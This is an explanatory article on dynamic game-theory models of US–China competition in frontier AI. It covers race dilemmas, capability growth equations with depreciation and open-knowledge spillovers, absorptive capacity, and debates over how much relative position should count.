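# Dynamic game models of US–China competition in frontier AI, with domestic investment and open-source knowledge

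## What is being modelled, and why does time matter?

Dynamic game models of US–China competition in frontier AI are mathematical models in which two countries build up AI capability over time. Each country invests at home and learns from what the other publishes, and each is worse off when it falls behind. Economists and political scientists use them to work out how much each country would spend and publish if it did the best it could for itself, given what it expected the other to do. A "game" is any situation in which the outcome of one party's choice depends on the choices of another. It is dynamic when the parties' choices this year change the position they choose from next year.

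Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, companies in the United States and China lead their development by a wide margin. That lead is the main reason for modelling only two players. The two governments take much the same view. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", and President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins".

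The models usually reduce each country's position to one number, its capability (k), meaning its stock of usable frontier AI ability. A country can add to that stock through its own investment (u) in chips, data centres, researchers and training runs. It can also absorb papers, code and open-weight models that others have published. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves), whether or not the developer also releases the data and code. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower starts six months behind a leader and gains both from its own research and from the leader's knowledge, which stops diffusing to it if it overtakes. In practice, knowledge also flows from the country behind to the country ahead. Airbnb reportedly runs a customer service application on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and MacCarthy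 (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, lists several other US companies that build on Chinese models.

### The race as a single move

Most recent game theory on the US–China race either leaves out time or treats it very simply, but it is still the best place to learn the vocabulary. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the US research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

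The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the country that reaches AGI first gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, its chance is three in four. Racing by either country lowers both payoffs by 1, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and loss of control. Each cell below gives country 1's expected payoff, then country 2's.

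| | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The countries are the players. A strategy is a player's full plan of action, which here is either "restrain" or "race". A payoff is what a player gets from a pair of strategies. If country 2 restrains, country 1 gets 7 by racing and 6 by restraining. If country 2 races, country 1 gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy for country 1, because it is better whatever country 2 does, and the same is true for country 2. Both race and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both countries racing is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

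If the shared harm rises from 1 to 3, each country's payoff is still 6 under joint restraint, but 3 under joint racing. A country that races alone gets 5, and its restrained rival gets 1. Neither country gains by leaving joint restraint or joint racing on its own, so both are equilibria, and the countries' problem becomes one of trust. Abraham and colleagues find the dividing line by comparing the shared harm with the increase in a country's expected prize from racing against a restrained rival, which here is (0.75 − 0.5) × (10 − 2) = 2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the harm is below 2 and a coordination game when it is above 2.

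Much of the public argument is about which side of that line the world is on. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts it on the prisoner's dilemma side. It models a country's security as its own capability minus a positive multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses ground. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), prefer the stag hunt, a coordination game in which hunters can bring down a stag together or settle for a rabbit each. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In the matrix above, that is true only if the shared harm outweighs the gain from racing and each country expects restraint from the other.

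*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, lets the players sabotage each other. Joint cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in a single round the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once shared risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation build up. The weight these results deserve depends on whether sabotage works. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by another RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country can carry it out without nuclear weapons. The essay is criticising a proposal to deter AI programmes by threatening sabotage, but if sabotage can do little damage, Root's first game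 also loses the option that drives its result.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economic field, would serve a country's own interest. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the cost of catastrophe, C, in the same units. For two evenly matched countries, a winner-takes-all prize and low technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1), their formulas imply that both countries race if C is below about 1.6, and that each pauses whatever the other does if C is above about 8.9. Between those values, both racing and both pausing are equilibria. Roussel and colleagues think that perceived C is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the government summits of 2023 and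 2024. These are good evidence of concern, but they fall well short of showing that either government puts C above 1.6.

### What the single move leaves out

In the moratorium model, changing the size of the lead can change what kind of game the countries are in. With C = 2.5, a joint pause is one of the equilibria if the countries are equal, but if one leads by 0.2 on the model's scale, the only equilibrium is for the leader to pause and the laggard to race. But the lead is a constant that neither country's actions can change. Roussel and colleagues list the one-shot structure first among their limitations.

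Time can create a dilemma that does not exist in a single round. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 1 each per round if both develop safely and 2 each if both cut corners, so within one round both do better by cutting corners. Over a race averaging nine rounds, with a final prize worth an expected 50 to each player, each earns 59 if both develop safely and 68 if both cut corners, before accounting for the risk of losing everything. That risk accumulates with unsafe play. Once it can exceed about 13% (1 − 59/68), both players would do better if both stayed safe, though cutting corners remains tempting in every round.

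One way to put time into a model is to repeat the same game. Abraham and colleagues do this by letting AGI arrive with some probability each round and giving both countries an interim return until it does. With the first set of numbers above and a 10% chance of arrival per round, joint restraint becomes an equilibrium if a round of restraint gives each country at least 0.11 more than racing alone would. If the chance of arrival is 50%, the required margin is 1. Restraint is harder to sustain when both countries expect AGI to arrive soon. Repetition helps cooperation here but hurts it in Root's paper, so its effect depends on the rest of the model.

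A repeated game also offers the same choices and rewards in the tenth round as in the first, whatever the countries have built in between. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, criticise repeated-game models of arms races because they leave no room for stocks of arms or knowledge that persist and change from one period to the next. A model can include such stocks as state variables, which are quantities that past actions change and that affect later payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for instance, define a developer's capability as the sum of all its past development speeds. In their model, the two developers' current capabilities and the progress of safety research capture everything about the past that still affects future payoffs.

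A short example path, again with illustrative numbers, shows what this changes. Country 1 starts with a capability of 100 and country 2 with 80, and each adds 20 a year through its own investment. Capability also depreciates by 20% a year (δ), because last year's best models count for less as the frontier moves on. In the second column, country 1 publishes nothing. In the third, it publishes everything, and each year country 2 turns a quarter of the gap into capability of its own, so its absorptive capacity (a) is 0.25.

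| Year | Country 1 | Country 2, nothing published | Country 2, everything published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 100 | 84 | 89 |
| 2 | 100 | 87.2 | 94.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 89.8 | 96.7 |
| 4 | 100 | 91.8 | 98.2 |

Country 1's lead shrinks from 20 to about 8 in four years, even though country 2 learns nothing from country 1 and spends no more. Depreciation alone causes this, because the country with more capability loses more each year. To keep a lead of 20, country 1 would have to outspend country 2 by 4 every year if it published nothing, or by 9 if it published everything. If country 1 skips a single year's investment, its capability drops to 80, and country 2 takes the lead with 84.

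How much weight a country gives to future payoffs depends on its discount rate (r). At 10% a year, a payoff of 1 next year counts as 1/1.1, or about 0.91, today. Suppose each unit of capability yields 1 a year for as long as it lasts, and 20% of capability goes obsolete each year (δ = 0.2). A unit built now yields 1 this year, 0.8 next year (worth 0.8/1.1 today), and so on, for a total of (1 + r)/(r + δ) = 1.1/0.3, or about 3.67. A one-shot calculation would count only the first year's 1. In continuous time the total is 1/(r + δ), and the sum r + δ appears often in dynamic models. If half of all capability went obsolete every year, the unit would be worth only 1.1/0.6, or about 1.83. Impatience and rapid obsolescence therefore both weaken the case for building now.

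A one-shot game also cannot represent how hard it is to undo publication. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed. Such a rule can stop future releases, but American firms would still have the weights they have already downloaded.

Each country in the table spends 20 a year whatever happens, so the table does not yet describe a game. A government that saw its lead shrinking might spend more or publish less, and its rival would plan for that response. The outcome then depends on whether the countries fix their whole investment paths at the start (an open-loop equilibrium) or choose at every moment based on current capabilities (a Markov perfect equilibrium).

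### Is a country a player?

An obvious objection to everything above is that neither government trains frontier models itself. The private sector produced more than 90% of the leading AI models of 2025, according to an analysis in *The National Interest* that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries set priorities and companies follow. Fudenberg and Koh take firms as their players and say in a footnote that their results might also apply to US–China competition.

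The usual reply is that "country 1" is shorthand for whoever its government can steer, or whose work it can access more easily than its rival can. Stafford and Trager list the tools: public spending, export controls on technology and data, limits on academic collaboration, nationalisation in the United States, and existing close ties between government and the technology sector in China. Events since they wrote have strengthened the point. MacCarthy describes a de facto licensing regime in which US officials use export controls to decide which American models reach the public. In China, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes government-guided equity funds, public computing infrastructure and vouchers that cut firms' costs for computing power and data.

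Treating each country as a single player works better for some choices than for others. A government that can block a release has real control over openness (s), the share of new knowledge that its country publishes. It has much less control over investment, which in the United States depends largely on what private companies and their investors expect to earn. American laboratories also compete with each other, so a company may publish a model to hurt a domestic competitor, a motive that is missing when the United States is modelled as a single player.

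The reply is weakest on what each country knows and how patient it is. In *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), a RAND model of mutual restraint, Sytsma and Moon found that a country whose AI industry is opaque even to its own government cannot prove that it is keeping to an agreement. Such a country may not know its own k, let alone its rival's. Roussel and colleagues add that the party in power in Washington focuses on the next presidential election, which makes a constant discount rate doubtful. The payoffs are also open to question. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026), Liu and Widder compared official texts with online discussion of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. US official texts treated the Nvidia chips behind it as a leaking chokepoint, and the Chinese state outlet Xinhua treated them as a failed blockade, while Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price. The desire to be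 ahead that the models attribute to a country may belong mostly to its officials. That is tolerable in a model of what governments do with the tools they have, but it is a poor basis for judging whether an equilibrium is good for the country's people.

The models draw on three older literatures. Work on arms races supplies the idea of stocks that each side builds because the other does. Stafford and Trager warn, however, that AI may bring increasing returns, whereas an extra warship matters less to a fleet of a hundred than to a fleet of one. Work on research-and-development races supplies the mathematics of timing. Fudenberg and Koh trace its development from models around 1980 with a single investment choice, through Reinganum's open-loop strategies of 1982, to games by Harris and Vickers in which firms watch each other and those behind may become discouraged. The literature on knowledge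 spillovers adds that an investor pays the full cost of a discovery but keeps only part of the advantage, because its rivals gain some of what it learns.

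## How does a country's capability grow from its own investment and from open knowledge?

To follow two countries over time, a modeller needs an equation for how fast capability changes. A country gains what it builds itself and what it absorbs from others, and it loses part of what it has to depreciation. For country 1:

dk₁/dt = u₁ + absorbed knowledge − δk₁

The left-hand side is the rate at which capability changes. Units are chosen so that one unit of investment builds one unit of capability. Returns diminish because investment costs (c/2)u², so building twice as much in a year costs four times as much. Depreciation is proportional to capability, so the capability of a country that absorbs no open knowledge settles at k = u/δ, where its yearly loss equals its investment. With δ = 0.2, investing 20 a year supports a capability of 100, and investing 30 supports 150.

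### Learning from current research, or catching up

Models differ mostly in how they fill in the middle term. In the flow form, a country learns from the research its rival is publishing now. If country 2 invests u₂ and publishes a share s₂ of the results, country 1 turns a fraction a of that into capability of its own:

dk₁/dt = u₁ + a·s₂·u₂ − δk₁

Country 1 gains the same amount from country 2's research whether it is ahead or behind, which makes sense only if the results are new to country 1. Past publications have no effect, so if country 2 stops its research, country 1 immediately stops learning from it.

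In the catch-up form, the country behind learns from the whole of the leader's advantage, however old. If country 1 leads and publishes everything, then:

dk₂/dt = u₂ + a(k₁ − k₂) − δk₂

Here a is a rate per year, and country 1 absorbs nothing. This assumes that capability lies on a single scale and that the leader already knows everything the follower knows. If the leader has published only a share s₁ of what it knows, a·s₁ replaces a.

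Growth economists have used the catch-up form since Nelson and Phelps's *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion and Economic Growth* (1965). In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel write a country's yearly gain in productivity as an innovation term plus a rate of imitation times the country's distance from the world frontier. In their equation, imitation adds nine times as much to the growth rate of a country at 50% of the frontier's productivity as to that of a country at 90%. Economists call this larger gain for countries further behind the advantage of backwardness.

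Subtracting country 2's equation from country 1's gives the equation for the gap, g = k₁ − k₂:

dg/dt = (u₁ − δk₁) − (u₂ + a·g − δk₂) = u₁ − u₂ − (δ + a)g

Absorption therefore acts like extra depreciation that applies only to the lead. If both countries invest equally, a lead halves every 0.69/(δ + a) years. With δ = 0.2, that is about 3.5 years without absorption and about 1.5 years with a = 0.25. If country 1 always invests more by the same amount, the gap settles at (u₁ − u₂)/(δ + a). The same equation holds when country 2 leads and g is negative.

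The flow form gives a different result:

dg/dt = (1 − a·s₁)u₁ − (1 − a·s₂)u₂ − δg

Publishing reduces the advantage a country gets from each unit of new investment, but does not change an existing lead. If the two countries invest and publish equally, both end up with more capability than if neither had published, but the gap closes no faster.

The next table shows one path of each form, with illustrative numbers. Country 1 invests 30 a year and has a capability of 150, while country 2 invests 20 and has a capability of 100. Neither has published before. Country 1 now starts to publish everything, and country 2 still publishes nothing. Capability depreciates by 20% a year, and *a* = 0.25.

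| Year | Country 1 | Country 2, flow form | Country 2, catch-up form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 107.5 | 112.5 |
| 2 | 150 | 113.5 | 119.4 |
| 3 | 150 | 118.3 | 123.2 |
| 4 | 150 | 122.1 | 125.2 |
| Long run | 150 | 137.5 | 127.8 |

Under the catch-up form, country 2 gains 12.5 from country 1 in the first year and less each year after that. Under the flow form it gains 7.5 every year, a quarter of country 1's investment, and by year 6 its capability is higher than under the catch-up form. With the flow form, country 2 eventually takes the lead if it invests more than three-quarters as much as country 1. With the catch-up form, it can take a lasting lead only by investing more than country 1.

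Papers and code that explain a training method fit the flow form fairly well, because a leading laboratory can use a good idea from a weaker one. Open weights seem to fit the catch-up form better. A follower can download a model better than any it could train, while a leader gains little capability from downloading a weaker one. The leader's companies may still save money by building products on the weaker model. The flow form also doesn't account for weights staying useful to a follower long after the research that produced them.

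### A common stock

In a third form, both countries' published work goes into one open knowledge pool, P, and both draw on it. Let x₁ be the capability that country 1 has built from research it keeps to itself. In the simplest version, each country can use the whole pool:

dP/dt = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ − δP

dx₁/dt = (1 − s₁)u₁ − δx₁

k₁ = x₁ + P

Country 2's capability is x₂ + P, so the pool P cancels out of the gap between the countries, which is x₁ − x₂. Published research therefore makes both countries more capable without giving either a lead.

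Research is partly a public good, meaning something that one party can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can keep others from using. Suppose country 1 builds one unit of capability and publishes half of the underlying research. Country 1 gains one unit and country 2 gains half a unit, so country 1 gets two-thirds of the total gain. If it publishes everything, it gets half. A country that counts only its own gain therefore invests less than would be best for both together, and one that minds its rival's progress has even less reason to invest. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, trace this free-rider problem to work by Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. Arrow argued that legal protection could never fully solve the problem, because using information productively reveals at least part of that information.

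Sharing can also change how growth behaves. In all the equations so far, a unit of investment builds one unit of capability however capable the country already is. That may be wrong for AI, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, divides how much an advance speeds up later research by how much harder it makes the next advance to find. The result is a reproduction number like the one for a disease. Above 1, each advance leads to larger ones, and below 1 the effect dies out. Burtsev shows that several research organisations can be below 1 separately and above 1 together. For example, if each country's number is 0.7 on its own, and each passes on improvements that add 0.4 to the other's research, the number for the two together is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so an advance in either country keeps growing.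 The growth equations above cannot produce this, which is a serious weakness if the true numbers are close to 1. Burtsev offers his scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts.

### What it takes to absorb

The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that learning is not free, unlike in the common pool above. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), they wrote that firms do research partly to be able to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. They called this ability absorptive capacity, and Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity*, quote their original definition of it as a firm's ability to "identify, assimilate and exploit knowledge from the environment". Cohen and Levinthal (1990), also titled *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as the ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial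 ends. They thought it depended mostly on what the learner already knew. For example, they cited an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew Pascal.

Leahy and Neary give the 1989 formula as follows:

usable outside research = rivals' research × γ(own research, difficulty)

The fraction γ lies between 0 and 1. It rises with the firm's own research and falls as the outside knowledge becomes harder to absorb. In the flow form, it replaces the constant a:

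dk₂/dt = u₂ + γ(u₂, h)·s₁·u₁ − δk₂

Cohen and Levinthal's argument does not depend on an exact function, but a simple one for illustration is γ = u/(u + h), where h is the difficulty. With h = 60 and country 2 investing 20, γ is 20/80 = 0.25, the same as the constant used above. Country 2 then absorbs 7.5 of the 30 that country 1 publishes each year. If country 2 cuts its own investment to 10, γ falls to 1/7 and it absorbs only 4.3. The cut of 10 therefore reduces its new capability by 13.2 a year.

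A country's own investment also helps it absorb open knowledge. At an investment of 20, one more unit gives country 2 that unit plus about 0.28 of extra absorbed knowledge. A unit of the rival's published research is therefore worth about 0.20 of a unit of country 2's own, instead of the 0.25 it would be worth without the extra absorption. Leahy and Neary prove the general result that when absorbing takes effort, a firm's own research is worth more to it and its rivals' research is worth less by comparison. In Cohen and Levinthal's theory, this extra return to own research is why spillovers can raise total research spending as well as lower it.

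A country's own research adds most to absorption when published knowledge is moderately hard to use. It adds nothing if anyone can use the knowledge without effort (h = 0), and very little if the knowledge is almost impossible to use. In the example, the extra return on a unit of investment is 0.24 at h = 5, peaks at 0.375 at h = 20 and falls to 0.12 at h = 200. Leahy and Neary criticise the 1989 formula on this point, because Cohen and Levinthal assumed that greater difficulty always makes own research more useful for learning. They also object that γ depends only on the learner's own research and not on how much there is to learn, so a country that can use a quarter of 100 papers can also use a quarter of 100,000. In a later version by Kamien and Zang, which Leahy and Neary prefer, usable knowledge grows less than proportionally with the rival's research.

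Treating absorptive capacity, a, as constant is a reasonable shortcut when both countries keep up large research programmes, but it gives implausible results when one of them stops. In the catch-up form with a = 0.25 and a leader at 150, a country that invests nothing still settles at a capability of 83. If its absorptive capacity fell to zero along with its investment, its capability would instead depreciate to zero.

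Cohen and Levinthal also thought that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field could find it hard to start again. It may fail to see which new developments matter, and the knowledge it missed makes later learning harder. They called this lockout. Aghion and Jaravel apply the idea to countries, and conclude that those with little absorptive capacity may fall further behind instead of catching up. To include this effect, a model would need to treat absorptive capacity as a state variable that builds up over years, as capability does.

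The main evidence comes from firms. Cohen and Levinthal used data on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms for 1975–77. They predicted that more outside knowledge would lead firms to do more research of their own when that knowledge was hard to use, as they believed basic science was. In one of their estimates, the effect of relevant basic science on research spending was 0.189, while the effect of applied science was −0.080. This supports the theory only indirectly, because they measured firms' spending, not their learning. Leahy and Neary cite a study closer to the case of countries, in which Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen found support for absorptive capacity in data on industries in thirteen OECD countries.

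In AI, absorptive capacity would include at least compute, engineers, data and tooling. Running or adapting a published model takes far less compute than training one, so a country short of chips can use open weights more easily than a paper that explains how to train a larger model. A country also needs engineers who can tell which results are worth using and make them work. Cohen and Levinthal note that a faster-moving field takes a larger staff just to keep up. Data matters because a general model usually needs examples from the task at hand. Tooling includes the software that tests an adapted model and connects it to other systems.

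Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* why even an open model takes work to use. A company that builds on one has to test how it behaves, connect its own data and tools, and adjust the product, and much of what it learns applies only to that family of models. They cite a count by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. Many people can evidently adapt open weights, but far fewer could train a successor, which is closer to what capability means in the game models. A country's absorptive capacity may therefore be high for using published models and low for improving on them. Xu and colleagues also treat openness as a matter of degree, from documentation to downloadable weights, so a single s doesn't capture differences in how much a reader can do with what a developer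 releases.

### A follower six months behind

*Agreements Have a Clock* applies the catch-up form to a rivalry like this one in the most detail. Its capability index runs from 0, for an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Diffusion of the leader's knowledge closes 10.6% of the gap each month, and capability does not depreciate. The follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and as its models get better at research. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at a capability of 1 as at 0. At the same date and capability, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. At the start, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

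A lead can be measured in several ways. The capability gap is the difference between the two countries on the index. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which is six months at the start. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped advancing, which is 12 months at the start. The catch-up time is longer than the lag because the follower learns less from the leader's example as the gap narrows.

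A simpler version, in which the follower's own research has a constant speed v, shows this clearly. In the notation used above, with a for the rate of diffusion, the gap after a halt shrinks at v + a·g and reaches zero after

(1/a) × ln(1 + a·g₀/v)

months, where g₀ is the gap when the leader stops. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, the follower closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest. Without diffusion, the lag and the catch-up time would be equal. The faster the follower's own research grows, the less a given gap protects the leader, so a leader can keep the same gap and still lose time to respond.

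If the leader slows to a constant speed w instead of stopping, the gap settles at (w − v)/a, the resting point of the gap equation above without depreciation. Diffusion can shrink the lead but cannot reverse it, so the leader stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the full model, that takes only 0.86% of its compute, compared with 50% at full speed. A leader moving that slowly would have almost no time to respond if the follower sped up. Halving the diffusion rate raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

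The 81% follows mostly from the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, which are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements. In the constant-speed version, with the same catch-up time, diffusion's share would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. Compute also grows at a fixed rate that neither country chooses, so the paper describes how a follower catches up but does not explain how much either country would invest.

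### Knowledge that nobody published

Diffusion in that calibration also covers more than open knowledge. *Agreements Have a Clock* attributes a lower diffusion rate to better algorithmic security, which would make no difference if the follower learned only from published work. Burtsev lists several ways one AI developer's advance helps others: published science, shared software, hiring from the same pool of workers, common infrastructure, and access to the same models or tools. Only some of these depend on a decision to publish.

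Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, requires only access to those outputs. A company that keeps its weights secret can therefore still leak knowledge through its paid service. How easily weights or methods can be stolen depends on security. Hiring moves know-how that may not be in any paper, but unlike copying, it takes the engineer away from the other country. Hiring also transfers knowledge more slowly than it might seem. Cohen and Levinthal cite evidence that new technical staff take considerable time to become fully effective, because much of what they need to know is specific to the firm.

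The simplest way to include these channels is to add a leakage rate, b, that does not depend on openness:

dg/dt = u₁ − u₂ − (δ + a·s₁ + b)g

Take δ = 0.2 and a = 0.25 as before, and suppose b is 0.1. With equal investment and full publication, a lead halves in about 1.3 years. If the leader publishes nothing, it halves in 2.3 years. A modeller who saw the lead halving in 1.3 years and attributed all the learning to publication would expect it to halve in 3.5 years if the leader stopped publishing, and would greatly overestimate how much stopping would prolong the lead.

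## What does a country lose by falling behind?

A country will pay to change the gap between itself and its rival only if the gap matters to it. American politicians often describe the cost of lagging as enormous. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes a warning from Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". The article itself rejects the idea of a race that the country must win at all costs. To put such claims into a model, a modeller needs a formula for what each country gets every year. For country 1 a simple one is:

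yearly payoff = k₁ + position term − (c/2)u₁²

The first term is the value of a country's capability regardless of what its rival has, for example through better medicine or higher productivity. One unit of capability is worth 1 a year. The last term is the cost of investment. The position term depends on the gap, g, and the shape of this term determines whether the leader or the laggard has more reason to invest. Country 2 has the same formula with −g in place of g.

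### Four shapes for the position term

The simplest position term is linear, θ × (k₁ − k₂), so a lead helps a country exactly as much as a lag of the same size hurts it. With θ = 1 and capabilities of 100 and 80, country 1 gains 20 a year from its position and country 2 loses 20. One more unit of capability improves a country's position by 1 whether it is ahead or behind, so two countries with the same costs invest the same amount. Each values a unit at 2, with 1 from direct use and 1 from position. But if both build one more unit, neither position changes and each gains only 1. The security measure in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* has this linear shape.

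The quadratic shape describes a country that wants to be ahead by some margin m and loses more and more as it falls short:

position term = −(q/2)(m − g)²

The graph is an upside-down parabola with its top at a lead of m. With q = 0.05 and m = 20, a country level with its rival loses 10 a year, one 10 behind loses 22.5, and one 20 behind loses 40. The first ten units of lag add 12.5 to the annual loss, and the next ten add 17.5. One more unit of capability is worth q(m − g), which is 2 to the country 20 behind and nothing to one 20 ahead. The laggard therefore has more reason to invest, which tends to close the gap. How much each country invests also depends on whether it expects the other to react.

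Two countries cannot both be 20 ahead, so some loss is unavoidable. Their combined loss is q(m² + g²), which is never below 20 a year in this example. The formula also stops making sense when a country's lead exceeds m. A country that is 30 ahead would lose 2.5 a year for being too far in front, and would gain by destroying some of its own capability. A modeller can either use the formula only for leads below m or set the loss to zero above that point.

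A one-sided term penalises lagging and gives no reward for leading:

position term = −θ × max(0, k₂ − k₁)

The graph slopes upward until the countries are level and is flat after that. It fits a government that fears being dominated but does not want to dominate. With θ = 1, a unit of capability improves the laggard's position by 1 and the leader's by 0. A leader that is unsure of its lead still has some reason to invest. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that it is behind, a unit improves its expected position by 0.3.

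The flat part makes expectations important. Suppose the countries start level, look only one year ahead and face a cost of c = 0.05. Each would invest 20 for direct use alone, and neither would ever invest more than 40. If one invests any amount from 20 to 40, the other's best reply is to match it, so every equal level of investment in that range is a Nash equilibrium. Two countries that expect each other to invest 40 can therefore end up spending twice as much as two that expect 20, even with the same payoff functions. With the linear term, both would invest 40 whatever they expected.

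Behavioural economists use a related formula for individuals, with different weights for someone who is ahead and someone who is behind. According to *Distribution*, an online chapter, most people care more about another person's welfare when they are better off than that person, and some who are worse off dislike the other's gains. This evidence about individuals applies only loosely to governments.

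With a threshold prize, the first country to reach some level of capability gains W and the other loses L. The stake is W + L, because the country that comes second both misses the prize and suffers the loss. A country that would gain nothing by winning but lose 40 by coming second has as much reason to race as one that would gain 40 by winning and lose nothing by coming second. Stafford and Trager model a race to a threshold with this kind of prize.

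Suppose W = 25 and L = 15, and a country's chance of arriving first is 1/(1 + e^(−g/10)), where g is its lead. The chance is 50% when the countries are level, 73% with a lead of 10 and 88% with a lead of 20. When they are level, one more unit of capability raises the chance by about 2.5 percentage points, which is worth 1. When one is 20 ahead, a unit adds only about 1 point, worth 0.42. The extra unit is worth the same to the leader and the laggard, since any chance one gains, the other loses. So both try hardest when the race is close and ease off as the gap widens. If the leader were certain to arrive first, the laggard would have no reason to try.

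The table shows how much one more unit of capability is worth to a country by improving its position. The values are yearly, except in the last row, where they are one-time because the prize comes only once.

| Position term | 20 behind | 10 behind | Level | 10 ahead | 20 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (θ = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic (q = 0.05, m = 20) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
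| One-sided (θ = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0, but losing a unit costs 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold prize (W + L = 40) | 0.42 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

### Should relative position count at all?

Political scientists debated this question in the 1980s and 1990s as the problem of relative gains. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco defended realism against scholars who thought that international institutions could help countries cooperate. Realists start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above countries that can enforce their promises, so a partner that grows stronger today may be a threat tomorrow. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) quotes Grieco's description of countries as "defensive positionalists", whose basic goal is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. Grieco concluded that a country will turn down an agreement that brings it large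 gains if it expects its partner to gain more.

Grieco also wrote this down as a formula, with a coefficient that does the same job as θ:

utility = own payoff − θ × (partner's payoff − own payoff)

Lieshout showed that Grieco's formula does not match his conclusion. Suppose an agreement gives a country 25 and its partner 60. By Grieco's verbal rule, the country refuses because its partner gains 35 more. But with θ = 0.7, its utility under the formula is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts. It would refuse only if θ were above 25/35, or about 0.71. The formula also gives a lead as much weight as a lag, although Grieco thought lags mattered more, so a one-sided term might fit his argument better.

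Lieshout's other objection is that a country should compare an agreement with what would happen without it. A country may hate to see an ally gain far more than it does, but still join the alliance if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. So in a model of AI rivalry, a large θ need not rule out an agreement if both countries expect something much worse without one.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, shifted the question to where the concern for relative gains comes from. In his model, countries care about relative gains because of the constraints they face, not because the theorist assumes they like being ahead. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist, explains this by comparing countries to firms. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it is a monopolist or one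 of many competitors, and explain differences in its behaviour by the market it is in. The essay adds that evidence about countries' behaviour cannot settle a dispute over what they want by nature, because that dispute is about assumptions.

The most important constraint is how much damage war would do to the countries fighting it. An essay on E-International Relations explains that cooperation is difficult when countries can fight with little loss, and becomes feasible when the expected losses are large enough to deter war. A rival's gains are dangerous if it can use them to attack successfully. A modeller could derive θ from this risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a crisis that relative capability would decide, and each unit of lag would add 25 to a country's losses in that crisis. Then θ = 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. If deterrence improved and the chance fell to 0.4%, θ would be 0.1,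 even though neither government's goals had changed.

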